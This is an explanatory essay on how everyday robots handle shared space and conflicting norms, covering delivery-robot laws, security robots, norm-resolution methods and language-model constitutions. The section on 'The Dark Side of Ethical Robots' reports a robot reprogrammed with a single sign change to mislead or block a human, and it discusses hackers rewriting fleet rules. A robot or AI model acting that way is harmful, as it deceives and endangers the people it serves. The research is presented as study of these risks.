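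In Next City's report, robot operators argue that their machines replace polluting motor vehicles that clog the streets. Bridgford says that missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest barriers in the pilot she worked on. In four American cities, Coco, one of the largest operators, shares the locations of obstacles such as badly parked scooters with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Trevor Thomas, who manages Santa Monica's programme, says complaints are infrequent, although Coco has 50 to 100 robots there.

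Robots take up part of the scarce pavement width, and they matter most where the pavement is already bad, although a broken pavement may well block a wheelchair user for longer than any robot does. The BlindSquare feature is useful to people who have the app, but it doesn't oblige a robot to get out of anybody's way. The scarcity of complaints is more encouraging, but it is weak evidence. To complain, somebody who has just squeezed past a robot must know that the city takes complaints and think it worth the trouble. Wheelchair users are also a small share of pedestrians, so even serious problems for them would produce few complaints.

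On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a group of Coco robots blocking the pavement. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company apologised and said that an error had made several robots change route simultaneously as they left their station. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* reported that residents were frustrated by robots causing traffic jams on pavements. Even if each robot yields to pedestrians, a group of them can block the pavement, so a fleet needs a limit on how many robots gather in one place.

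People can also refuse to let a robot pass. In October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia until a crowd gathered and somebody called the police. She ignored officers' instructions to move, and they cited her for disorderly conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. She told CNN she had assumed she had more rights than the robot. She had been blocking robots for months, usually for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, to protest about jobs, pedestrian safety and cameras.

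In one respect she does, because Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians but requires them to yield to people on foot and to cyclists. However, the right to go first does not include a right to exclude others from the pavement, and Marvin would have no right to exclude a human courier. Her stronger argument is that nobody asked the city's pedestrians whether they wanted to share the pavement with machines. Robots that yielded more reliably would not answer this objection, since she thinks they should not be there.

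### Whether a robot may ask people to move

When a human courier with a heavy trolley says "excuse me", people make room. In the Open Roboethics initiative's small survey about lifts, respondents wanted a robot carrying urgent mail to speak to the person in its way. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that tested what happens when a robot does this.

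In an online study, 335 people each saw a humanoid delivery robot at a lift too small for both of them. They had first read a text that led them to expect either a submissive or an assertive robot. The robot asked for priority with a polite appeal or a command, and either went in first or waited for the next lift. People accepted the robot less when it violated their expectations by going first or by giving a command. Most let the robot go first, and accepted this, only when they had been led to expect an assertive robot and it asked politely.

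Babel and colleagues conclude that designers may have to change what people expect of robots as well as how robots talk. They suggest that the public may need to learn to see a robot carrying urgent medicine as an equal. A hospital could apply this modestly by posting a notice that its emergency robots go first, but a delivery company could just as easily apply it to robots carrying sandwiches. The experiment shows how a robot can get people to give way, but not whether they should. It also did not inconvenience participants, since nobody had to miss a real lift. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann likewise look for strategies that get a robot its way while remaining acceptable to people. A strategy that does both could still be used for an errand that does not deserve priority.

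The law might not let a robot ask people to let it pass. Fiedler writes that robots in traffic may use only certain acoustic devices, and only to warn people, so a robot needs a special permit even to say "hello". This rule keeps the streets quieter, but a robot stuck behind someone can then only wait or sound a warning, which most people would find ruder than a spoken request.

A robot's requests work only if people listen, and children often do not. In "Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots" (2015), Dražen Brščić and colleagues had a robot patrol a Japanese shopping centre and politely ask anyone blocking its path to step aside. Some children kept obstructing it, and a few insulted, kicked or punched it. In a related study, the researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously mistreated the robot. Most saw it as more like a person than a machine, and about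 half thought it could perceive what they were doing, so a more humanlike voice or face probably would not have protected it.

Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when such abuse was likely, based on factors including how long the children had been with the robot, how many people were nearby and how tall they were. When the risk rose, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person, who was likely to be a parent. This reduced abuse in the shopping centre. The solution is clever because it relies on adults to enforce a norm that the robot cannot enforce itself. But the model treated anyone below about 1.4 metres as a child, so the robot might also flee from a short adult or a wheelchair user. It also relies on parents who have not agreed to supervise other people's children around the robot.

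### Robots that watch and correct people

A security robot's owner sends it out to watch people and sometimes to tell them off. The case for using one is that it can patrol all night without getting bored and can spare a human guard a dangerous encounter.

A robot's authority is easiest to defend when it enforces a rule that nearly everyone present accepts. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues tested a robot that managed queues at a public event. They modelled its behaviour on that of human guards because people might not accept instructions or reprimands from a robot. A queue suits this approach because the people waiting want somebody to keep order, and anyone the robot corrects by mistake can point to the person in front.

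In 2021, public agencies in Singapore gave two patrol robots called Xavier a much broader task. For three weeks, the robots drove around a busy town centre looking for smoking in prohibited areas, badly parked bicycles, illegal street selling and gatherings larger than the pandemic rules allowed. They alerted a command centre and displayed messages to the people concerned. Some of these rules were more contentious than queueing rules. A robot can count six people at a table, but it cannot easily find out that one of them has only stopped to ask for directions. A human officer could ask, and could decide not to act.

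In 2017, an animal charity in San Francisco hired a Knightscope robot to patrol around its building after break-ins and vandalism. Its staff wanted to feel safe on their way to their cars. Critics objected to the robot's purpose rather than its steering, accusing the charity of using it to drive away homeless people. The city threatened to fine the charity for operating the robot on the pavement without a permit. The people in tents were bystanders too, and they had far fewer places to go than the staff.

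People may also expect help from a robot that looks like a guard. NBC News reported in 2019 that a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on a police patrol robot because a fight had broken out nearby. The robot told her to step out of the way and then drove on, playing music. The button was not yet connected to the police. If a robot looks like it has a certain role, people will rely on it to perform that role's duties, and this woman lost time because she did.

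Delivery robots need cameras to navigate, so they also film the people around them. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics had given footage from one of its robots to Los Angeles police after someone tried to steal the robot. Coco's head of government relations told Next City that the data its robots collect is "completely anonymized". *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops in Brussels where 40 people from the city's administration, companies and universities discussed service robots. Their worries included surveillance and the feeling of "being watched". Half of the participants were civil servants and more than a third came from industry, so people who merely walk past robots had little say.

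A robot that uses video only to avoid obstacles, such as a dog in its path, does not need to keep pictures of people. It could delete video within minutes unless there has been an accident, which would remove most of the video's value for surveillance. A patrol robot cannot adopt the same rule, because recording people is much of what its owner pays for. The people who use a place should have a say in whether such a robot patrols it at all.

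### Delivery-robot laws in late 2026

More than 20 American states legally treat delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Limits on the robots differ widely from place to place.

| Place | Top speed on pavements | Weight, size or other limit | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Act 106 of 2020 | 12 mph (19 km/h) | 550 lb (250 kg) without cargo | To pedestrians and cyclists |
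| Washington State, law of 2019 | 6 mph (10 km/h) | 120 lb (54 kg) without cargo | To pedestrians and cyclists |
| Japan, road traffic law from April 2023 | 6 km/h | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | To pedestrians |
| San Francisco, testing rules of 2017 | 3 mph (5 km/h) | Nine robots in the whole city; a person within 30 feet | To pedestrians |
| Miami-Dade County, draft of 2026 | 8 mph (13 km/h); 6 mph in busy areas | No waiting over 30 minutes, with exceptions | To pedestrians at all times |

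All five require the robot to yield, but their different speed limits affect how well it can do so. With the reaction time and braking used earlier for a hospital robot (0.3 seconds and 1 metre per second squared), a robot at Japan's limit stops within two metres. At Pennsylvania's limit of 19 km/h, it would need 16 metres. A fast robot would have better brakes, and operators usually drive more slowly than the law allows, but a robot approaching someone from behind at 19 km/h has hardly any time to give way. Speed limits also don't prevent every injury. Engadget mentions a man in New Jersey who broke his shoulder when a delivery robot hit his bicycle.

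The Miami-Dade draft regulated robots' behaviour in more detail than most. According to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026), it would have banned robots from obstructing crossings, wheelchair ramps, hydrants and bus stops, and required them to stop completely before entering a crossing. Operators would have needed annual permits, a contact available around the clock and live supervision of their robots. Fines would have run up to $500. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) reported that the draft's sponsor, Commissioner Micky Steinberg, wanted to balance pedestrian safety and quality of life without stopping the robots, and promised a review after a year to avoid overregulation.

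By 2 December the plan had failed because of its cost, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026). The county estimated that two inspectors and a clerk would cost $251,773 a year, which would take more than 500 fines at the top rate to cover. County code forbids regulation that costs more than it raises in fees. Higher permit fees might have solved the problem, and operators do profit from a pavement that the public pays for, but higher fees would be hardest on small companies.

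Other cities try robots out first. Glendale, California, adopted a one-year pilot that lets two operators run 30 robots each. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the city can cancel the agreements for "convenience" alone with 30 days' notice. One council member who loves the robots still wanted companies to respond faster when robots break down, and two members, including the mayor, voted against the pilot. FOX 13 News' *St. Petersburg City Council considers autonomous food delivery robots* reports that a council member in the Florida city proposed robots as a way to help small restaurants in districts with little parking. In Belgium, the road code used to require a driver for every moving vehicle. Since 2018 the minister has been able to grant temporary exemptions for pilots, though van der Schoor and colleagues complain that permission too often depends on individual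 decisions.

PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026) describes a Philadelphia bill that would charge 5% of the cost of each robot delivery or 50 cents, whichever is greater. Councilmember Jim Harrity, who introduced it, said the bill was meant to protect his neighbours' jobs. The tax would reduce the number of robots, but the rate would not depend on whether they block ramps.

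A common standard could spare each city from writing its own rules. ISO 4448, a planned series on "public-area mobile robots", is meant to cover matters such as how robots behave on pavements, use the kerb and signal to people. ISO 13482 leaves out much of this. ISO published the first part of the series in 2024 as a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. Later parts could help most with things that ought to be the same everywhere, such as the sound blind people use to recognise a robot or the way two companies' robots avoid blocking each other. A standard binds an operator only if a law, a permit or a contract refers to it, and a city would still have to pay somebody to check that operators comply.

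## How a robot can decide when norms conflict

A city might require delivery robots to stop for pedestrians but forbid them to stop on a dropped kerb. In a dense crowd, a robot already on a dropped kerb cannot obey both rules. Tomic and colleagues' software would not help, because it searches for behaviour that satisfies every norm, and none exists in this case.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that in standard logics of obligation, two duties that cannot both be fulfilled imply that everything is obligatory. Software using such a logic could deduce from a conflict about a kerb that it must drive into the traffic. Designers therefore need a procedure for deciding which norm gives way. Researchers have proposed several kinds, which differ mainly in what people have to supply in advance.

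### Weighted norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz write a norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is its weight and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic. This logic adds a few expressions about time to ordinary logic, such as "at the next step", "at every future step" and "until". They gave a simulated robot vacuum cleaner four norms:

- at every future step, all rooms are clean (weight 1);
- the robot does not talk to a person until that person has stopped speaking (weight 5);
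- the robot is never damaged (weight 200);
- no human is ever injured (weight 40,000).

The robot also has a model of the house, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. At each step it may suspend a norm, at a cost equal to the norm's weight. Before the robot starts, the software works out which policy (a choice of action for every situation) has the lowest expected cost:

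C = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a violation counted 1% less for every step the robot put it off.

In one simulation, the robot found a puddle that would damage it. The penalty was 2.97 for waiting three steps for the water to evaporate and 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot waited. In another, it found broken glass, and a person in the next room had a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step would have been at least 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage to itself.

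In the last simulation, the robot could now warn the person, who was on the telephone. It interrupted the call, for an expected penalty of about 4, and then left the broken glass on the floor forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for an endlessly dirty room adds up to only 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), which is less than the penalty for the damage. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would add up to 1,000, and the robot would clean up the glass. This seemingly technical setting therefore determines whether somebody has to live with broken glass, and Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

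The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the software had exact values for all the probabilities, which a real robot would not have. The amount of calculation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms at each step, and 20 give over a million.

### A spill at two in the morning

Suppose a household robot finds cooking oil on the kitchen floor at 2 a.m. Its 80-year-old owner is asleep in the next room. Cleaning the floor would make ten minutes of noise. If the robot waits until 7 a.m., there is a 2% chance that she will come in, slip and hurt herself.

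Kasenberg and Scheutz's weight for an injury is 40,000, and their weight of 5 for interrupting someone can stand for each minute of noise at night. Leaving out the discount and the small chance that she falls during the cleaning, the robot compares:

- clean now: 10 × 5 = 50;
- wait: 0.02 × 40,000 = 800.

It cleans. If her family raises the weight of quiet to 100, cleaning costs 1,000 and the robot waits.

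| Weight of a minute's noise | Chance of injury by morning | Cost of cleaning | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 50 | 800 | Clean |
| 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 800 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.1% | 50 | 40 | Wait |

With a 2% chance of injury, the decision changes when the weight on quiet exceeds 80. At that weight, 500 minutes of noise are as bad as one injury. A family could sensibly discuss that comparison, but few people would see it in the weights 80 and 40,000.

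The last row uses the original weights and changes only the estimate of the danger. A robot with well-chosen weights will still make the wrong choice if it misjudges how often its owner gets up at night.

A third option may be better than either. The robot could park beside the oil with its light on and speak only if she comes in. If that cut the chance of an injury to 0.05%, its expected cost would be 20, lower than both alternatives in every row. But the software can choose this option only if the designers included it among the robot's actions.

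### Principles learned from cases

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and has to balance three duties: helping the patient benefit from the medicine, preventing the harm of missing it, and respecting the patient's autonomy. They avoided setting the weights of these duties by hand.

Researchers gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had already settled what was right. The program used inductive logic to find a general rule that fit the cases. The rule it found was that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

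The principle is fixed before the robot goes into use. For each medicine, an overseer (usually a doctor) enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm from missing it and how soon that harm would occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit and how soon the patient would lose it. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far it is fulfilling or violating each duty. It reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so, and emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

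The Andersons ran this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine and talk. They present it as a first demonstration with only a few possible actions. It is therefore evidence that a robot can apply such a principle, but not that patients would be happy with the result.

The values come from the people who judged the cases and from the doctor's estimates of harm and benefit. The Andersons believe that most ethicists would agree about most situations in a narrow field of work, and that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it could exclude many decisions. Vanderelst and Willems's respondents, for example, disagreed about whether a robot should report refusals that risk only moderate illness. Ethicists may agree more often than the public does, but the Andersons offer no survey to show it.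 They also assume that the patient is a competent adult, so their robot's principle does not cover someone with dementia.

### Rules with exceptions

Other researchers write the exceptions down. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 for turning broad principles into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. A rule for the spill might read:

*when SpillFound then CleanSpill within 10 minutes, unless quietHours then GuardSpill, unless ownerAwake then CleanSpill*

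*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that if several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. The robot therefore guards the oil while its owner sleeps and cleans it up if she is awake. It acts the same way whether the chance of a fall is 2% or 0.1%, unless somebody adds a condition about risk. This makes the rule cruder than the weighted calculation but much easier for her family to check.

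A household robot is likely to get its rules from several people. If one person wrote "clean spills within ten minutes" and another wrote "no cleaning for eight hours after eleven at night", software could find the conflict before anything was spilled. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks for five faults, including conflicts, redundant rules, and rule sets that are too weak or too strict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate such rules into a form that standard logic software can use, but adds that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

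In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a wheeled, one-armed robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. They want ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users to draw up the rules together. In their sample rules, a robot that finds somebody on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not agree, it must not call during those four minutes. A separate rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

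One checking tool found that these rules can conflict. If the person refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the rules both require and forbid a call. Another tool found that the robot could never call for someone unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot agree to it. To fix this, designers have to give the robot a way to check whether the person is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" The rules are samples chosen to illustrate the method, so they do not show how common such faults are. But the second fault could be fatal, and a designer might easily overlook it.

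Calinescu and colleagues resolve the smoke-alarm conflict by cutting the ban on calling to one minute. This makes the rules consistent, but a person who refuses help can then delay the call for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Louis, who wants nobody rushing round when he falls, would lose three minutes of delay because of a conflict that concerns only smoke. An exception for smoke would seem to respect his wishes better. The tools can confirm that either change removes the contradiction, but people have to notice how each one affects someone like Louis.

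Conflicts can also stop a robot altogether. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent settings change. The new settings forbid the tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck.

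### Robots that bend their rules

Nobody can write an exception for every situation, so Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, let a simulated care robot break its rules. Its two rules are to obey the resident and to report her to a care worker if she acknowledges a reminder to take her medicine but doesn't take it.

The robot compares its situation with stored cases on which a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience has given an opinion. It may break a rule if the most similar cases support this and the result fits the robot's "character". The character consists of three settings: how much the robot values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

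Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six situations. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker after the first false acknowledgement. They differed when the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses. A robot set to prioritise her autonomy and tolerate risk reminded her a few times, then recorded the refusal and left her alone. One set to put her wellbeing first eventually alerted the care worker. A third was set to prioritise autonomy but accept very little risk, so it kept reminding her.

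Two ethicists rated the robots from 1 to 5, taking each robot's character into account. Nearly all the ratings were 3 or higher. One ethicist gave the only 2, for repeated reminders about a painkiller, but gave the more cautious robot a 3 for identical behaviour. Judging a robot by its character seems risky here, because the resident hears the same reminders either way.

A care home could adjust such a robot by changing three settings or adding a few cases, which is much less work than rewriting its rules. But the settings are coarse. For example, no combination would make the robot report a missed painkiller quickly but leave alone a refusal of blood pressure medicine, which a resident with severe chronic pain might want. The expert opinions also all came from one practitioner. Ramanayake and Nallur say they simplified the system to illustrate the idea and do not intend it for real use.

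### Arguments between stakeholders

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), by Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre, proposes an architecture for including more people's norms in a robot's decisions. It is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. The software contains a model of each stakeholder's norms, because the stakeholders cannot meet every time the robot has to decide. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes three steps that the software tries in order.

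First, it checks how the stakeholders' arguments relate to each other. In the spill example, the owner's norms support keeping quiet because she is asleep, while the manufacturer's support cleaning because oil is slippery. If a sensor shows that she has got up, the argument for quiet no longer holds and the robot cleans.

If she is still asleep, the software combines the stakeholders' norms and knowledge. The owner may have said that the robot can wake her to prevent a likely fall. Her daughter may have told it that her mother walks through the kitchen at about three every night. Neither statement is enough to decide alone, but together they support cleaning.

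If this also fails, the software falls back on a rule about whose view prevails in the circumstances. For example, the rule might put the owner first at night unless there is a fire. On a night without a fire, the robot would then leave the oil until morning.

Jiminy could make better use of what people know than a SLEEC rule with two fixed exceptions, and the robot can explain which argument prevailed. But the outcome depends on whom the designers include. A neighbour who can hear the robot through the wall has no say unless somebody has modelled her norms too. The designers also have to write the rule for which stakeholder prevails, and that rule decides the hardest cases. The standard example of Jiminy is a smart home worked out on paper, which is much weaker evidence than a test with a robot.

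### Simulated consequences

A robot can also predict the result of each possible action and choose the action with the best one. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) puts this process in a separate "ethical layer" that can override the rest of the robot's software. One part generates possible actions, another predicts their outcomes and a third scores them.

They tested it with two Nao robots, one of which played a human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. There were two destinations, and in most trials one was dangerous. About once a second, the ethical layer considered up to five places where the robot could go and predicted where both machines would end up. It scored each outcome for each machine with the formula

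q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the machine's distance from the danger in metres. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot and 0.92 half a metre away. If the "human" was in danger or had given an order, only the human's score counted. Otherwise the robot added its own.

This scoring approximates Asimov's Three Laws, which put human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Without orders, the robot avoided the dangerous spot, but it went there when ordered to. When the "human" headed for danger, the robot blocked its path. If the robot had orders to go elsewhere, it carried them out afterwards.

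The robots were real, but the task was very easy. The ethical layer assumed that the "human" would walk in a straight line towards whatever it was looking at. Overhead cameras tracked both machines, and the software was given the dangerous location in advance. The "human" moved at only 3 centimetres a second, while the robot could move at 8. That is too slow to stop an 80-year-old on her way to an oily kitchen.

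Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's laws as an illustration and doubt that the laws suit practical use. They suggest that the same layer could run the Andersons' medicine reminders, with a health worker or a database supplying the predicted harms and benefits.

### How an ethical robot becomes an unethical one

A robot that predicts what will hurt people can use the same predictions to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and a Nao again played the human. The other robot had access to the correct answer.

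When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the ethical robot waved its arms to point out the right one. The researchers then changed one line of code. In the preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they give the three versions, in which q_h is the score for the human and q_e the score for the robot:

- ethical: q = q_h;
- egoistic: q = q_e;
- aggressive: q = −q_h.

The egoistic robot went straight to the winning button, sometimes blocking the "human". The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was about to choose correctly. It gained nothing from this and did it only because a minus sign had made the "human's" loss its goal.

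Vanderelst and Winfield think that dishonest manufacturers could exploit this, and that users or technicians could choose harmful settings by mistake or on purpose. They worry most about hackers, who could change the rules of a whole fleet at once. Encryption or a check with a secure server would help, but probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker. They conclude with serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

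The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since the aggressive robot was dangerous because it could predict what the "human" would do. Many robots without explicit ethics need that ability too. A delivery robot has to predict where pedestrians will walk, and a shop robot may predict what customers will buy. Removing the ethical rules would leave those predictions available to an attacker. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that an explicitly ethical robot is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules control its behaviour. This is a better reason to protect the rules closely than to leave them out.

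Their advice on settings is harder to reconcile with robots that a care home can tune. In 2016, they listed different settings for different users as an advantage of the ethical layer. By 2018, they thought it safest to give users no access to the settings. A manufacturer could compromise by fixing the outer limits and letting the home adjust the robot within them. For example, residents could choose how many reminders they get but could not switch off the alarm for a missed dose of insulin. The limits would still need protection from hackers and from the manufacturer itself.

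### Written constitutions

A robot run by a language model can follow a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that designers put into the model's instructions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave a model a constitution, a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction, and asked it whether the instruction broke the constitution. In one example, somebody told a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identified a fire hazard and proposed turning the stove off first.

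Researchers at Google DeepMind had AI models write many of the rules. A model took an ordinary photograph of a home or office and proposed a dangerous change, such as putting a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. Other software combined the rules into constitutions, which it also amended.

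The constitutions were tested on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about safe and desirable behaviour that draws partly on hospital injury reports. Amending one constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution. It still differed from people's judgements in almost one case in six, although models stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro have since been released.

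A constitution may require a robot to keep quiet at night and also to deal with hazards. If the constitution doesn't rank these rules, the language model has to decide which to follow in the case of the oil in the kitchen, and the owner cannot look up how much weight it gave each one. The values come partly from the AI models that drafted the rules and partly from the people who voted on which actions were desirable. Sermanet and colleagues admit that desirability is subjective, and they do not recommend one constitution for everyone.

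They also found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised, whereas short, general ones depend more on the model being well-intentioned. This is a reason to prefer long constitutions even though they take more work to check, but a constitution doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit it.

The latest version of the benchmark is ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google's newest reasoning model for robots beat its predecessor and other leading models in separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot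 when somebody came close and let it resume work once the area was clear.

These are the company's own results, and they mostly concern physical safety. The ability to ask for help is more relevant to conflicts between norms, but a robot deciding whether to wake its owner at 2 a.m. would have to wake her to ask. Google treats such judgement as one safeguard among several, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

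### Values the software cannot justify

All of these methods start from values that they cannot justify. Kasenberg and Scheutz's software finds the policy that minimises weighted norm violations, even if the weights are absurd. Learning the weights from examples would not solve this problem, because somebody would still have to judge the examples. Jiminy can show which stakeholder's argument won, but not whether the designers chose the right stakeholders.

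The methods can still help people correct their values. Somebody who thinks a robot should never call for help without consent may change their mind when the tool shows that the robot could not call for help when someone is unconscious. Their own concern for the unconscious person, not the tool, makes this consequence unacceptable to them.

This arguably asks too much of robots. A night nurse cannot prove that a patient's sleep matters less than a clean floor either, but people still accept that she has to make decisions. Writing down a robot's values may already be an improvement, because people can then examine and criticise them. At St. Olavs Hospital, the robots' priority for the lifts also expressed a value. If somebody had shown the nurses a written rule that "linen goes before patients", they would probably have objected before the first robot arrived.

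This is a strong argument for writing the values down, but people may still not understand them. The number 40,000 looks precise, although two researchers picked it for a simulation, and few people would connect a discount factor of 0.99 with broken glass. People also need a way to change values they object to, and who should have the authority to make those changes is a separate question.

Designers can at least translate the numbers into choices that people recognise. With the original weights, one injury is as bad as 800 nights with ten minutes of noise each. At the weight where the robot's decision changes, one injury is as bad as 50 such nights. The woman who sleeps next to the kitchen can say how many of these nights she would accept to avoid one bad fall, without knowing any temporal logic.

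## Settling norms domain by domain

The woman who sleeps next to the kitchen can decide how many noisy nights she would accept to avoid a bad fall. Her answer settles how a robot should behave in her home at night, but not how it should behave in a pharmacy queue, where other people are waiting for other reasons.

Given this limit, the domain-by-domain proposal is that designers and regulators should stop looking for one complete code for all everyday robots. Each domain should have its own norms, settled by a procedure that the people affected can accept. They do not have to accept every resulting rule. A care home resident, for example, may lose an argument about the cleaning robot but still accept how the decision was made. The people affected include bystanders, so a delivery company and its customers cannot settle by contract how robots should behave on the pavement.

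People who disagree about what a hospital is for may still agree on who should hear complaints about its robots, which partly answers the argument from disputed institutions.

### Walzer's spheres and Nissenbaum's contexts

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that no single principle can govern the distribution of every good. Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books summarised some of Walzer's examples: medicine should be distributed according to need, punishment and honours according to desert, and higher education according to talent. Walzer objected less to inequality within a sphere than to people using success in one sphere to get their way in another, which he called tyranny. A rich man may own a bigger boat than his neighbour, but his money should not get him an earlier operation. By this standard, the mistake with the Trondheim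 lifts was to base a decision on saving porters' time when it should have depended on patients' needs.

Dworkin replied in *The New York Review of Books* that people do not share the meanings on which Walzer relied, and argue endlessly about what each good is for. Walzer answered there that nobody can distribute goods properly without understanding what they mean to the people concerned. That is true, but it doesn't help when those people disagree. Linda Mullenix, in *The Limits of Complex Equality* (1984), complained that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and offered no clear method for resolving conflicts.

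The book contains a partial answer. Walzer wrote that where people disagree about the meaning of a good, justice requires ways for them to express the disagreement and to have it adjudicated. The domain-by-domain proposal depends mostly on this part of his theory.

Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), built on Walzer's spheres to explain what is wrong with much surveillance. On her account, sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its context. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of patients, who can properly tell a doctor about their physical condition but have no reason to reveal their salary.

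Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes each norm by three independent parameters:

- the actors, meaning the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "as required by law".

If a care robot tells a nurse that a resident has refused tablets, the resident is the subject of the information, the robot is the sender and the nurse is the recipient. The terms might be that the home told the resident beforehand what the nurse can see. If the robot tells the resident's daughter instead, sharing the same fact on the same terms may breach the resident's privacy. A rule that only classes health data as "sensitive" does not distinguish between these two cases.

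Nissenbaum also explains how to judge a new practice against an established one, by comparing first how each affects people's interests, then whether each is fair and respects other general values, and finally how well each serves the purposes of the context. The last comparison can change the result. Reporting every refused tablet to the nurse seems to serve residents' health, but residents who know about the reports may hide their tablets instead, and the nurse would then know less than before.

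Her theory covers only information. The proposal extends it to noise, touch and right of way, where acceptable behaviour also depends on who is dealing with whom and on what terms.

### Six steps

A care home could settle its robot's norms as follows:

1. Draw the boundary around an activity with its own purpose and roles. The bedroom corridor at night may need different norms from the dining room at lunch.
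2. List everyone the robot affects, including cleaners, visiting relatives and a neighbour who can hear it through the wall.
3. Separate the rules that these people already agree on from those they dispute. Knocking probably belongs on the first list and reporting refused tablets on the second.
4. Decide who rules on each disputed matter.
5. Set a default for each rule, and limits within which individuals may change it.
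6. Hear complaints, and review the rules on fixed dates.

The hardest part is deciding who should settle each question. In a care home, a resident should normally decide on conduct that affects only her, such as when the robot may wake her. A nurse is better placed to judge when missed doses become dangerous. If a complaint is about the home itself, someone outside it should decide. The supplier can explain what the robot is able to do but should not decide any of these questions.

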